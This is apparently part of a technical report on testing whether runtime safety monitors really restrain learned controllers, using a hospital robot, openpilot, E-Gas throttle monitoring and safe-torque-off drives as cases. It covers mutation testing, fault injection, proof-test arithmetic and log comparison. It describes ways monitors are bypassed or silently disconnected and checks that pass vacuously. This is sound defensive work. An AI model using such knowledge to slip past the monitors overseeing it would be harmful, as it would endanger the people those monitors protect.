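The expected number of tests should be calculated from the definitions of the checks, because a number typed in by hand goes out of date as soon as someone adds a check. For example, a robot's monitor with two zones and three sensors needs at least six obstacle tests, one for each combination of zone and sensor. A script can calculate that number from the monitor's configuration file.

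The repaired gate failed on its next run, with the same 6-of-8 result it had accepted for two weeks. It passed again only after the team had fixed the underlying problems and every check ran. Jeon also wrote eleven tests for the new decision rule, and six of them failed on the old code. The most useful test input was one that causes no checks to run, because ordinary test data never reveal this fault.

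Jeon's account concerns one anonymised system that outsiders cannot inspect, and it does not show how common such gates are. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, suggest they are not rare. They examined a catalogue of automatic checks on the work of software agents and found 47 that could pass when what they were supposed to check was absent. All 47 had passed review and shipped. The catalogue was their own, so the number is weak evidence about other people's code.

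Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish this fault from a second one, in which the component being checked supplies the answer. On the hospital robot, a test has this second fault if it queries the monitor's active status or reads "capped at 0.3" in the monitor's log. Counting the checks doesn't reveal the fault, since the test runs every time. The test needs to read a value that the monitor does not control, such as the speed that reaches the base driver.

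### Deleting each blocking statement in turn

A complete count shows that every check ran, but not that any of them would fail if the monitor were broken. Jeon's repaired gate had this gap because it still did not check whether the detectors found what they should. Separate work on the same system found a detector that was working by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points, and the gate would still have passed if that detector had stopped working.

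Mutation testing addresses this by breaking the code on purpose and seeing whether the tests notice. Hill used a simple form of it on a program that verifies evidence files. The program contained 112 statements that each record a reason for rejecting a file. Hill's script replaced one of them with a statement that does nothing, ran all the tests, restored it and went on to the next. If any test failed, the script counted the deletion as caught. The score is

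$$\frac{\text{deletions caught}}{\text{blocking statements} - \text{exclusions}},$$

where the exclusions are statements that no test input can reach. On the first run, the tests caught 37 of the 112 deletions. The other 75 statements could have disappeared from the program without any test failing.

The same method works on a monitor. Suppose the hospital robot's speed limit is this function:

```python
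def limit(v, scan, scan_age):
    if not math.isfinite(v):
        v = 0.0
    if scan_age > 0.2:
        v = 0.0
    if person_near(scan):
        v = min(v, 0.3)
    return v
```

Suppose a safety monitor has three blocking statements, which deal with invalid numbers, old scans and nearby people, and the team has written two tests. One supplies a fresh scan of a person a metre away, and the other supplies an old scan of the same person. Both command 1.5 metres per second and require a result of at most 0.3. Deleting the cap for nearby people makes the first test fail. Deleting the stop for old scans makes neither test fail, because the old scan also shows a person and the cap still reduces the speed to 0.3. Deleting the check for invalid numbers also goes undetected, because no test covers it. The suite detects only one of the three deletions, although the team believed it had tested the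 stop for old scans.

A better test of that stop uses an old scan of an empty corridor and requires a speed of exactly zero. Hill had the same problem and made each new test require the exact list of reasons for rejection, so that a test could not pass because a different check had caused the rejection.

The most important deletions for testing the connection are outside the `limit` function. An engineer can delete the line in the control loop that calls `limit`, the monitor's entry in the launch file, or the instruction that sends the smoother's output to the monitor. Tests that call `limit` directly will still pass after any of these deletions. A test catches them only if it starts the robot's software from the real launch file and measures what arrives at a simulated base.

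Teams often fix a bug and add a test for it. When Hill did this for four known faults, the score only went from 37 of 112 to 39 of 119, because the fixes added seven blocking statements, most of them untested. Writing a test for each deletion the tests had missed raised the score to 112 of 119. Hill points out that this improvement was partly guaranteed, since each new test was designed to detect one particular deletion. Still, a robot maker that adds one test after each incident should not assume that the rest of the monitor is any better tested.

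A mutation score can be high without showing that the tests are good. One of Hill's runs scored 119 out of 119 because the test suite was already failing before the script deleted anything, so the script counted every deletion as caught. The script now runs only if all the tests pass on the unaltered program. It also needs the expected number of blocking statements as an input. If a programmer moves four of them into one shared function, the script finds a single statement whose deletion is easy to catch, and the score rises although the tests are no better.

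Deleting statements to check the test suite cannot reveal a missing statement. For example, the `limit` function above does not cap reverse speed, so a command of −1.5 metres per second passes through even with a person behind the robot, and the test suite could still get a perfect score. A perfect score on one kind of damage also may not carry over to another. Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their checks until they rejected all 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, but the checks then accepted 23.3% of the work damaged in a new way.

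Serban and Micskei, who tried mutation testing on railway braking software from Knorr-Bremse, consider it well suited to safety-critical industry but resource-intensive and difficult to use. For a small monitor tested purely in software, the resources required are a weak reason not to use it. Hill's script worked through 143 deletions in under six minutes on an ordinary Apple computer. If each deletion needed ten minutes on real hardware, the same run would take about 24 hours, so it makes sense to test most deletions in software and use hardware only for those that affect the connection.

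### What openpilot's safety tests cover

openpilot's safety code, which decides whether steering and speed commands may go out to the car, has more systematic tests than most robot software. The README of *opendbc*, in a version from when comma.ai recommended its comma 3X device, lists unit tests of the safety logic for every supported car variant. The tests must run every line of the safety code, or the build fails. Automatic tools also check the code against MISRA C, a set of rules for writing critical software in the C language. Before each release, according to comma.ai's *Safety* page, the company also tests openpilot in simulation, on the actual hardware and in cars.

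The README also mentions a mutation test, but only for the MISRA checks. The test presumably breaks coding rules on purpose to see whether the tools report the violations. This is a sensible way to catch tools that pass code without checking it, but it does not show whether the unit tests would fail if a steering limit were missing. comma.ai may have extended the mutation test since then.

Requiring tests to run every line does not ensure that they check what each line does. Hill cites a study of a parser whose tests ran 83% of its statements and checked none of its results. Deleting a blocking statement does not lower the coverage figure, because the deleted line no longer needs covering. If somebody removes the line that withdraws permission to send commands when the driver presses the brake, the tests could still run 100% of the remaining code. The suite catches the deletion only if some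 test presses the brake, tries to send a steering command and requires the firmware to block it. An engineer can check whether the suite would catch it by deleting that line and running the suite for each car variant.

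## Injecting faults into the controller's output

Even a test suite that catches every deleted line usually runs only on a simulated base. An engineer can test whether the monitor restrains the real wheels by using fault injection, which means deliberately introducing a wrong value, a delay or a failure to see whether the protection responds. In the most direct version, the engineer replaces the learned controller's output with a command that the monitor must reject and measures what the motors do. This is much faster than waiting for the policy to send a dangerous command, because a well-trained policy rarely sends one.

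### A test on the hospital robot

The whole test takes an afternoon:

1. Put the robot on a stand so that its wheels turn freely, and clear the area in front of the scanner.
2. Replace the neural network's output with a constant 1, which the wrapper converts into 1.5 metres per second. The wheels should reach that speed.
3. Move a dummy to within two metres. The wheels should begin to slow within 0.6 seconds and settle at 0.3 metres per second or less.
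4. Leave the dummy there and inject a command for 0.2 metres per second. The wheels should turn at 0.2.
5. Take the dummy away, inject 1.5 again and kill the monitor once the wheels are at full speed. The wheels should stop.
6. Remove the injector, restart the robot and confirm that it slows for the dummy under its own policy.

The 0.6 seconds comes from the earlier braking example. With an instant verdict, the robot had 0.92 metres to spare, and at full speed it covers that distance in 0.61 seconds.

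Steps 2 and 4 matter as much as the dangerous commands, because a robot with a flat battery would pass steps 3 and 5, and so would one whose monitor blocks everything. Hobbs and colleagues say a monitor that can intervene should let a safe input through unaltered. Step 2 also confirms that the injected command reaches the wheels when nothing should stop it.

The engineer should read the speed from the wheel encoders or a separate tachometer. On a robot whose load correction doubles every speed, the monitor's log would show a correct 0.3 in step 3 while the wheels turned at 0.6.

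VALU3S, a European project on testing automated systems, published short test cases for a motor controller. In one, the tester induces a serious fault and keeps it active, and the controller must enter its fallback state within a set time and order the motor to its safe state. In another, the tester sends an ordinary command, and the controller must acknowledge that it carried out the command. For the purpose of this report, both tests would also need to check what the motor does, because a controller can give or acknowledge an order while the motor does something else.

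### Where to inject

| Injection point | Example | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy output | Replace the network's output with 1 | Every later step, from the wrapper to the wheels | Commands from other programs |
| Message bus | Change a velocity message, or add one | One chosen route, including routes the policy does not normally use | Every step before the injection |
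| Monitor input | Give the monitor a scan that contains a person | Whether an adverse verdict slows the wheels | Whether real scans arrive and show people |
| Monitor process | Kill, freeze or slow the monitor | Whether commands get through without it | The monitor's judgement |
| Actuator feedback | Report 0.3 while the wheels turn at 1.5 | Whether anything notices that the motors are not following | The route of the command |

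The policy's output is the natural place to start injecting faults because a command injected there passes through the most steps. This doesn't test the docking program or the joystick, which have their own routes to the motors, so the engineer also injects a command where each of them writes. If a docking message makes the wheels turn at full speed while the dummy stands in front of the robot, the test has confirmed the bypass that the trace suggested.

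Adding a message is easier than changing one, but it can spoil the test. If an injector publishes 1.5 on a channel where the smoother is also publishing 0, the next program receives both, and the result depends on which arrives last. Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues (*Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, 2018) therefore intercept messages in a running robot, change one field and pass everything else on, so the robot starts up normally and its control loops keep getting feedback. On a shared bus, the engineer has to split the line and put the injector between the two parts, as with a gateway. The injector also adds a delay, which the engineer can measure by passing messages through unchanged.

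Killing the monitor and freezing it are separate tests, because a program can freeze without exiting, like the drone program that froze but kept sending heartbeats. On Linux, `kill -STOP` freezes a program and `kill -CONT` resumes it, so the engineer can also check whether a monitor frozen for ten seconds forwards an equally old command when it resumes. If the launch system automatically restarts a killed monitor, the engineer should also watch the wheels throughout the restart.

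An engineer who injects false feedback needs an independent measurement to judge the outcome. For example, if the injector falsifies the encoder readings, the engineer needs to use the tachometer instead of the encoders.

### Which faults to inject

| Fault | On the hospital robot | Required result at the wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Out of range | A command for 5 m/s | No more than 1.5 m/s, or a stop |
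| Not a number | NaN as the forward speed, while moving | A stop |
| Frozen | The command stays at 1.5 m/s while the dummy approaches | 0.3 m/s or less once it is within two metres |
| Delayed | A command from before a stop arrives after it | No movement |
| Missing | No commands for two seconds, at full speed | A stop |
| Wrong unit | 0.4 m/s sent in km/h, as 1.44, with the dummy near | 0.3 m/s or less |
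| Plausible but unsafe | 0.8 m/s with the dummy a metre away | 0.3 m/s or less |

An out-of-range command is weak evidence that the monitor is connected to the controller's output, though engineers tend to begin with it because it is the easiest to write. The hospital robot cannot exceed 1.5 metres per second, so its wheels respond to a command for 5 metres per second in the same way with or without a monitor. A command for 0.8 metres per second is allowed everywhere except near a person, so if the wheels slow down when it is sent there, the monitor is almost certainly the reason.

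Unusual values are worth injecting because they expose checks that work on ordinary numbers but fail on others. Hutchison and colleagues tested a robot that compared its current speed with a limit. When they set the current speed to NaN, the comparison was never true and the robot sped up indefinitely. On another vehicle, a fault appeared only in reverse, because the software compared the signed speed with the limit and a negative number is always below it. Of the more than 150 bugs they analysed, 42% could be triggered by one faulty value in one field of one message. Testers should therefore be able to find a good share of such bugs by trying a short list of unusual values in one field at a time.

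Hutchison and colleagues usually left timestamps and sequence numbers alone, because altering them mostly led to rejected messages and seldom revealed interesting bugs. That would be a poor rule for testing a monitor, since rejecting old data is part of its job.

 A test of the monitor should include a scan with an old timestamp and an old scan with a new one.

An injected fault should last longer than the protection is designed to tolerate. *Enforcing Timeliness and Safety in Mission-Critical Systems*, by Casimiro, Gouveia and Rufino, describes a safety kernel, a small trusted part of a vehicle's software. The kernel declares an input late only after a set number of failures in a row, so that one late message does not change the vehicle's behaviour. A tester who delays a single message would see no reaction and might wrongly conclude that the timeout was disconnected. The engineer should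 also note how long the protection took to respond.

### What to record

For each injection, the engineer should record whether the monitor detected the fault, whether the actuator's behaviour changed, how long the change took, and what state the machine ended up in. The engineer also has to confirm that the fault occurred. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh, 2018) describes an openpilot campaign in which only 3,678 of 5,640 planned faults became active, because the driving situation meant to trigger the others never arose. Counting the inactive faults as ones the car survived would have made it look much safer than it was.

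Detection and intervention need separate columns because their combinations point to different faults. If the log shows a verdict but the wheels don't slow, the verdict has no effect, perhaps because the monitor is in report-only mode. If the wheels slow without a verdict, some other protection acted, and the monitor remains untested. If neither happens, the monitor either misclassified the scene or never received the data, and the engineer can find out which by forcing the verdict "person near" and repeating the run.

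In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) injected faulty high-level commands into a simulated car, such as commands to skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted area, in 108 runs per method. With no monitor, the car completed 44% of its missions. A monitor that checked only the current state detected the fault in 41% of runs, but the completion rate stayed at 44%.

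The monitor triggered the fallback about 30 times per run, so its verdicts did change the commands, although those figures alone could reasonably suggest that it was disconnected. Tsai and Hariri explain that it often intervened when the mission was already hard to save. Their own monitor, which predicts the next few steps, raised completion to 73% with about five fallbacks per run. In all 30 runs that failed with their monitor, the fallback activated but did not prevent the failure.

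The results table also needs a column for how often the monitor rejects safe commands. On runs without faults, Tsai and Hariri's monitor rejected 8% of feasible commands at the prediction length they considered the best compromise. A rate like that might tempt hospital staff to switch off a robot's monitor.

### What a delay costs

A machine moving at speed $v$ covers a distance $d = vt$ during a delay $t$. For a car at 15 metres per second (about 34 miles per hour), a delay of 200 milliseconds costs

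$$d = 15 \times 0.2 = 3 \text{ metres}.$$

A car travelling at 15 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 18.75 metres to stop. If an obstacle is exactly that far away and braking starts 3 metres late, the car hits it at 6 metres per second.

Timing should start when the dangerous condition begins and stop when the measured speed starts to change. That interval includes the scanner's cycle, the monitor's calculation, the messages and the time the brakes take to respond. A monitor that logs only its own calculation time might record 20 of the 200 milliseconds. The start and stop times also need to come from the same clock, since two computers whose clocks differ by 50 milliseconds would add an error of 75 centimetres to the result.

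The engineer should vary the moment of injection and report the longest delay, not only the average. If a monitor runs every 100 milliseconds, a fault that arrives just before a cycle waits almost no time, while one that arrives just after waits nearly 100 milliseconds. Casimiro and colleagues propose measuring with a hardware observer attached to the computer's internal bus. The observer timestamps events without adding code to the software under test, so it doesn't slow that software down, and it keeps working if the software hangs.

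### How many injections are enough

Suppose the monitor fails to stop a dangerous command with probability $p$, independently each time. The chance of seeing no misses in $n$ injections is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which that chance is still at least 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 injections and no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 injections with no misses. A single miss in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the miss also has to be explained. Only confirmed injections count towards $n$, and they have to differ in ways that matter, because repeating the same command 300 times in a deterministic simulator amounts to one test.

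The bound applies only to the path and configuration that the engineer sampled. Suppose the hospital robot's monitor blocks all 300 commands injected at the policy's output, giving an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate. Suppose also that the untested docking program sends a tenth of all movement commands and always bypasses the monitor. The miss rate over all dangerous commands could then be 10%, ten times the bound. More injections at the policy's output would lower the calculated bound without changing the real rate.

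If the monitor misses every unsafe command on a path, a single injection will show it. It therefore makes sense to inject one plausible but unsafe command on every path in every operating mode before injecting hundreds on the busiest paths to look for intermittent faults. If a bypass is open 1% of the time, about 300 injections are needed for a 95% chance of detecting it at least once.

The same limit applies to the kinds of fault tested. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 5,000 random injections on driving software from Nvidia and Baidu over several weeks without causing a hazard. By the formula, that puts the hazard rate for such faults below 0.06%. They then used a statistical model of the car to search for the moments and values that would do the most harm. The search took under four hours and found 561 faults, 460 of which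 caused a hazard in simulation. The bound was correct for random faults but would have been badly misleading if applied to the worst ones.

Some researchers use measured rates of this kind in larger safety calculations. According to *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), Kaczmarek models a monitor by its miss rate, false-alarm rate and distribution of delays, and derives a bound on the risk of failure over a fixed period. The paper objects that the errors an attacker causes by corrupting the monitor's inputs are not random, so no measured rate describes them. A learned controller that keeps returning to the one situation the monitor misses would cause much the same problem without an attacker.

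### Simulator, bench or real machine

A simulator makes it practical to run thousands of dangerous tests, but its command path may differ from the machine's. For example, openpilot's simulator leaves out the panda's checks. *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022) dealt with this by injecting only values that the panda's limits allow. This was sensible for studying attacks, but it assumed that a real panda would block everything else.

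In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real control computers, bus and firmware run on a bench, connected to a simulator that replaces the car. Such a test would include the panda and realistic delays, but not the brakes or anything a technician has changed on a particular vehicle.

Only the real machine has the actual wiring and settings, so every path needs at least one injection on that machine. The hospital robot's stand makes this safe for most faults. But wheels turning freely on the stand slow down more easily than wheels under a loaded robot, so the engineer should repeat the delay measurement on the floor, with a soft dummy, an emergency stop within reach and nobody in the way.

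An injector can also change the system under test. To inject faults into module outputs, Jha and colleagues had to mark variables in the source code and recompile. They noticed no difference in running time, but a defect in the released build, such as a missing launch-file entry, might not exist in the recompiled one. Intercepting messages outside the program is a safer way to test a connection.

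### Published campaigns

Few published campaigns set out to test whether a monitor is connected. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Synergistic Simplex*. They recorded a learned driving model's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle in the lane, so that the car behaved as if the model had not seen it. The car collided in all ten runs without a safety layer and stopped every time with either of two versions of the layer. Because the replayed commands were the same, only the safety layer can explain the difference, so the experiment does test the connection, but only inside the simulator. Ten runs without a collision also leave a 95% upper bound of 26% on the collision rate, and the true bound may be higher because the setup was deliberately repeatable and the runs may not be independent.

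A second experiment tested the harmless case, with the obstacle in a neighbouring lane. The older version of the layer braked needlessly and finished one route in ten. The newer one, which also uses the learned model's estimate of the lane markings, finished seven in ten. But an error in that estimate can now affect the safety layer, and Bansal and colleagues assume in their tests that the estimate is correct.

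Tsai and Hariri's simulator replaced rejected commands with a fallback, but their campaign mainly compared how well different monitors judge commands. Most of their runs used a planner with hand-written rules. In a smaller trial with a learned driving policy and 36 runs per method, their monitor raised mission completion from 28% to 75%.

In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested learned policies for robot arms without a separate monitor, so they did not test the connection between a controller and its monitor. In simulation, they altered camera input, instructions, surroundings, actions and timing, for example by making one arm let go of an object before the other was ready, or by delaying one arm's commands. The most useful part of their method here is that they checked that the fault had taken effect before judging a run. They obtained valid evidence for 63 of the 74 combinations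 of task, policy and fault that they tried. In 82 valid runs, the robot completed its task but violated a safety rule along the way, so a test that records only task success would have passed all of them.

The older work comes from robustness testing at Carnegie Mellon University, where Hutchison and colleagues applied their tool to 17 robots, vehicles and software libraries over five years. In the tool's design for ground vehicles, presented in Koopman (2018), one component changes messages on the vehicle's bus as they pass, and a separate one reads the bus and checks whether the vehicle broke a safety rule. A connection test needs that separation. But most of the bugs they describe in detail, including both speed-limit faults, were in how software handled a value. In the one system for which Hutchison and colleagues give a figure, 64% of the bugs broke a safety rule without any crash or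 hang, so a tester who watched only for crashes would have missed them. The survey *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026) covers later tools that generate such inputs automatically. One varies a vehicle's control parameters and uses unstable movement as a sign that it is getting close to a bug.

Two fault-injection campaigns by overlapping teams tested whole driving systems. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes injecting faults into sensor data, the driving network and the underlying hardware and software, and counting completed missions and violations per kilometre. In the other campaign, which included the search for harmful faults described above, the researchers also corrupted the final throttle, brake and steering values. Both campaigns measured how well a driving system tolerates errors. Much of that tolerance came from the software recalculating its commands many times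 a second, which overwrote a single bad value before it had much effect. Neither campaign tested whether a particular monitor could block a command, and no earlier check can catch a fault injected into the final throttle value.

Rubaiyat and colleagues injected their openpilot faults into the radar, camera and car-sensor data, again in simulation. The driver received no alert in 30.5% of the 1,316 hazards that followed. When there was an alert, it came 2.7 to 6.1 seconds before the hazard on average, depending on the scenario, which is longer than the 1.8 seconds the paper gives as a typical reaction time. These results concern judgement and warnings, and a warning works only if the driver acts on it. The campaign did not examine whether any check could block a command on its way to the car.

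### The objection that injected faults are artificial

Failure rates measured with injected faults may not hold in service, because the injected commands can differ from the dangerous ones a real policy produces. A real policy does not fail by sending a constant 1, for example, and nobody knows how often it will send NaN. A monitor that stops 300 injected commands may therefore still stop fewer than 99% of the dangerous commands that the policy produces in a year of service.

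This objection is much weaker against a claim about wiring. If an injected command for 1.5 metres per second reaches the wheels with a dummy in front of the robot, the same command from the policy could take the same route, because the motors respond to the number they receive, whatever produced it. A pass proves less than a failure does, since software can treat values differently and another command might still get through. This is a reason to inject several types of fault on each path.

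Engineers can also make the faults more realistic by borrowing Bansal and colleagues' method: they record the commands that the hospital robot's own policy sends in an empty corridor, then replay them with the dummy in place. The policy really produced every replayed command, but for a different scene.

Developers can misjudge which inputs are realistic. Hutchison and colleagues reported a bug that let a robot arm swing far enough to hit its own base. The developers dismissed the input as implausible, then triggered the bug by accident a few weeks later and seriously damaged an expensive tool on the end of the arm. That is one anecdote, but Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, say that this kind of stress testing commonly finds defects that extensive field testing has missed, including a lack of necessary redundancy.

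## Testing the shut-off path and comparing logs in service

A fault-injection test shows only how the robot behaved that day. A later software update may restore the standard launch file, along with the renaming rule that the hospital's engineer had deleted, so that the smoother's commands again go straight to the base. A restart can return the monitor to report-only mode if somebody turned that mode off in memory without saving the change. A technician who replaces a motor drive may bridge its stop input with wire to get the motor turning on the bench, then leave the wire in. None of these changes affects how the robot drives in an empty corridor.

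Older industries deal with this by testing protections repeatedly for as long as the machine is in use. Bosch Motorsport's *Prepare Data Base*, a manual page for an electronic throttle system, requires a check before each commissioning of the vehicle. It also makes the customer responsible for activating the throttle diagnosis and setting its parameters correctly. In ordinary cars, the engine computer does much of this testing itself.

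### Three levels of monitoring in an engine computer

In a car with an electronic accelerator, a computer reads the pedal's position and drives a small motor that opens the throttle, so a computer fault could make the car accelerate with the driver's foot off the pedal. Whiteberry (2019) writes in *E-gas Monitoring Concept* that Audi, BMW, Porsche, VW and Daimler compared their engine systems and found that all five companies monitored them in much the same way. They agreed on a common standard, E-Gas, which suppliers can also use.

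*EGAS Architecture Concept*, an engineer's guide to the standard, describes three levels:

1. The function level does the ordinary work. It reads the pedal, controls the engine and checks its own sensors and outputs for faults.
2. The function-monitoring level checks the function level's inputs, outputs and operation. If the driver has released the pedal but the engine is still pulling hard, this level triggers a reaction.
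3. The controller-monitoring level checks the computer on which the other two run. A separate monitoring module sends it questions, and if the answers are wrong, the module triggers a reaction without relying on that computer.

A question might be a number on which the computer performs a fixed series of calculations. The module checks that the result is correct and arrived on time. This is a harder test than a heartbeat, which a frozen program can keep sending. But the answer has to come from the function monitoring code. If a small routine looks it up in a table instead, the computer can answer every question correctly even after the monitoring has stopped.

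*Electric Throttle Control*, by Mauser and Thurner, describes a two-processor system in which each processor can check the other. Its designers considered the software correct and looked for hardware faults, such as damaged memory. Designers can't assume that a learned controller is correct, because a neural network can run without error on working hardware and still command a speed of 1.5 metres per second next to a patient. Question-and-answer checks can therefore confirm that the hospital robot's computer works, but only the function monitoring can catch that command.

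The fifteenth E-Gas guideline requires a test of the redundant shut-off paths in every driving cycle, which runs from starting the engine to switching it off. A shut-off path is the route through which a monitor's decision physically cuts or limits the actuator's power. Drivers may go for years without needing it, so a break in it would otherwise stay hidden until an emergency. For example, before the engine starts, the software could open the throttle slightly, trigger one shut-off path and check that the throttle springs closed, then repeat this with the other path. Triggering both at once would prove only that at least one of them works.

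To test the shut-off path, the monitoring software needs direct access to the actuators. AUTOSAR (2020), an industry partnership that standardises car software, therefore includes an E-Gas feature that lets the monitoring software itself test the throttle and fuel injectors.

Suppliers have since offered the three levels for other machines. dSPACE sells a computer with a safety concept derived from E-Gas for use in prototype driver-assistance and autonomous vehicles. IAV's *Autonomous vehicles can rely on these chassis functions* (2021) describes a version for automated cars in which the third level's main jobs include checking that the monitoring level still works. The chipmaker Texas Instruments (2023) considers E-Gas suitable beyond engines if it fits the machine's time limits, environment and options for diagnosis.

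The hospital robot has no ignition key and may run for weeks without a restart, so its designer has to tie the test to another cycle, and charging is a natural choice. Each time the robot leaves its dock, it could drive at 0.5 metres per second towards a dummy fixed to the wall three metres away. The wheels have to slow to 0.3 metres per second once the dummy is within two metres.

### Test pulses in a motor drive

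Many industrial motor drives have a stop input called safe torque off. *Safe torque off function*, from a drive manual, explains that opening the circuit removes the control voltage from the transistors that feed the motor, which then coasts to a stop. The hospital robot may also need a brake, because it would roll 5.6 metres from top speed if friction slowed it at only 0.2 metres per second squared.

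The circuit usually has two channels, and voltage on both allows the motor to run. If a damaged wire touches the supply, its channel stays on even after the safety controller switches it off. Nobody would notice in normal operation, when the channel is on anyway. Engineers find such faults with test pulses, gaps in the signal too short to affect the motor. Texas Instruments (2017) describes a design that works roughly as follows:

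1. While the motor runs, the safety controller switches a channel off for one millisecond and then on again.
2. A microcontroller in the drive looks for the gap. If it finds none, it concludes that the input is stuck on.
3. The microcontroller sends its own short pulses to the two switches that power the transistors' driver circuits, and reads back the output of each switch.
4. If an input or a switch is stuck on, the microcontroller turns off all six transistors, and the motor loses its torque.

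The design also reports an error if only one channel switches off and the other does not follow within a set time.

Kollmorgen's *OSSD* gives the timing for another drive. Each pulse lasts 150 microseconds to 1 millisecond, and pulses come 100 milliseconds to 1 second apart. The drive goes into a fault state if it detects no pulse for 5 seconds or if pulses on different channels overlap three times in a row. Separate timing matters because if two wires touch, the voltage on one can fill the gap in the other, and simultaneous pulses would never reveal the contact. The drive ignores test pulses with one of its safety options, so an engineer has to check which option the machine has.

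Test pulses check only the part of the path between where they start and where they are read back. If the robot's monitor writes "blocked" to a log but never signals the safety controller, the pulse tests can pass every second for years without revealing the fault.

A manual proof test, which exercises the protection to reveal hidden failures, can cover more. In *The Safe torque off function*, the technician starts the motor, opens the circuit and checks that the motor stops, then tries to restart it and checks that it stays still. *Perfect proof test procedure* describes a full version and a simplified one. In the full version, the technician opens both channels together and then each separately, and the drive has to show a different fault code for each. The simplified version leaves out the separate openings. It would pass a drive with one channel stuck on, because the other channel would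 still stop the motor.

### The proof-test arithmetic

Suppose hidden disconnections occur at random at a rate $\lambda$ and somebody tests the connection every $\tau$ hours. The chance of a disconnection between two tests is about $\lambda\tau$. On average it happens halfway through the interval and lasts until the next test, so the average chance of being unprotected at any given moment is about

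$$\frac{\lambda \tau}{2}.$$

With one disconnection per 10,000 hours and a test every 1,000 hours, that is $0.0001 \times 1000 / 2$, or 5%. With a test every 8 hours, it is 0.04%. The approximation works when $\lambda\tau$ is small.

These figures assume that the test exercises the whole path. Suppose the 8-hour test covers 90% of it, disconnections are equally likely everywhere along it, and the rest goes untested for 10,000 hours. The average is then

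$$0.9 \times \frac{0.0001 \times 8}{2} + 0.1 \times \frac{0.0001 \times 10{,}000}{2} = 0.00036 + 0.05,$$

or about 5% again. Replacing the 8-hour test with pulses every second would cut the first term to almost nothing and leave the total at 5%. A full test every 1,000 hours, in addition to the partial one every 8, would bring it down to about 0.5%. On the hospital robot, the untested tenth might be the link from the scanner to the monitor, if the frequent test only forces the verdict "person near". Driving towards a real dummy includes that link.

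Aerotech's *Safe Torque Off Input (STO)* calls for a manual test once a year, once every three months or once a day, depending on the level of safety the machine's builder claims. Aerotech gives a mean time to dangerous failure of more than 1,000 years, so by the same formula the average is below 0.05% even with yearly tests. That figure covers only the drive and doesn't account for a technician leaving a wire in its stop input.

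With an average of 5%, the monitor's misses come together rather than being evenly spread at one person in twenty. It gives full protection for long periods and then, on average, none for 500 hours. If the hospital robot needs its speed cap 20 times an hour, it goes past about 10,000 people too fast before the next test.

Disconnections also aren't purely random, since updates, restarts and repairs cause many of them. Testing straight after each of these events finds the resulting faults without waiting for the next scheduled test. The robot should therefore stay out of service after an update or repair until it passes the test, even if the repaired part seems unrelated to the monitor.

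Tests can cause disconnections too, as happened with the padlock at Buncefield. If a technician leaves the protection off after one test in 1,000 and nobody notices until the next test, the robot spends about 0.1% of its time unprotected as a result. That is more than the 0.04% from random faults with 8-hour tests, and testing more often doesn't reduce the 0.1%. Automatic tests that restore the settings are better for frequent use, provided somebody has checked the restoring step.

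### Comparing the logs

Between tests, an engineer can check the robot's logs for signs of a disconnected monitor. In example requirements for hybrid cars' accelerator systems, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, proposes that the car save data every time a fault makes it move to a safe state. The data include the nature of the fault, when the system detected it, how long the move took, and the torque at each stage. These records help engineers study interventions that happened, but a disconnected monitor causes no move to a safe state and so leaves no record, which is why the hospital robot has to log continuously.

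For each command, the log needs four entries:

- the proposed command, as it leaves the policy's wrapper
- the monitor's verdict, with the speed it allows
- the sent command, recorded after the last conversion (the applied action, in the terms of some robot interfaces)
- the actuator feedback, here the measured speed of the wheels

Every command gets a sequence number when it leaves the wrapper and keeps it all the way to the base. If the smoother turns one command into five, all five carry the number of the original. Wheel measurements have no such number, so the engineer matches them to commands by time, which requires all the programs to share a clock. A related rule in E-Gas requires the engine computer to check that messages from other computers are current.

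The feedback should reach the log without passing through the monitor. The data on the Cambrian signallers' screen, by contrast, came through the program that had failed.

A script can then search for mismatches:

| Mismatch | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| A sent command has no verdict | Another program writes to the motors |
| The verdict is "blocked", but the sent command equals the proposal | The verdict has no effect |
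| The sent command differs from the one the monitor approved | A later step changes the value |
| The verdict is later than the sent command | The software doesn't wait for the monitor |
| A number from before a stop reappears after it | The queue kept its old commands |
| Sequence numbers are missing | The logger lost records, or the commands took another route |
| The wheels turn without a matching sent command | A route exists that the log doesn't cover |

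The last mismatch can be the hardest to see, because each program's own log looks correct. Suppose the hospital adds a stop zone in front of the robot, in which the monitor blocks all movement. Somebody steps into it, and the log shows the following, with speeds in metres per second:

| Number | Time (s) | Proposed | Verdict | Sent | Expected at wheels | Measured at wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
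| 4100 | 205.0 | 0.8 | allowed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4110 | 205.5 | 0.8 | blocked | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4120 | 206.0 | 0.8 | blocked | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 4130 | 206.5 | 0.8 | blocked | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

When the monitor blocks command 4110 at 205.5 seconds, the wheels are still turning at 0.8 metres per second, which is expected because the robot has not had time to brake. It brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it should slow to 0.3 metres per second by 206.0 seconds. It has not slowed by then, and at 206.5 seconds it is still moving at 0.8 metres per second, having travelled 80 centimetres since the block. Someone who read only the monitor's verdicts would count this as a successful intervention.

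The table doesn't identify the cause. The docking program may be sending its own speed over the robot's internal bus, or a motor drive may be ignoring the zero. A recording of every message on the bus would show which. If it contains other speed commands, a second program is sending them, and if it contains only zeros, the fault is in the drive.

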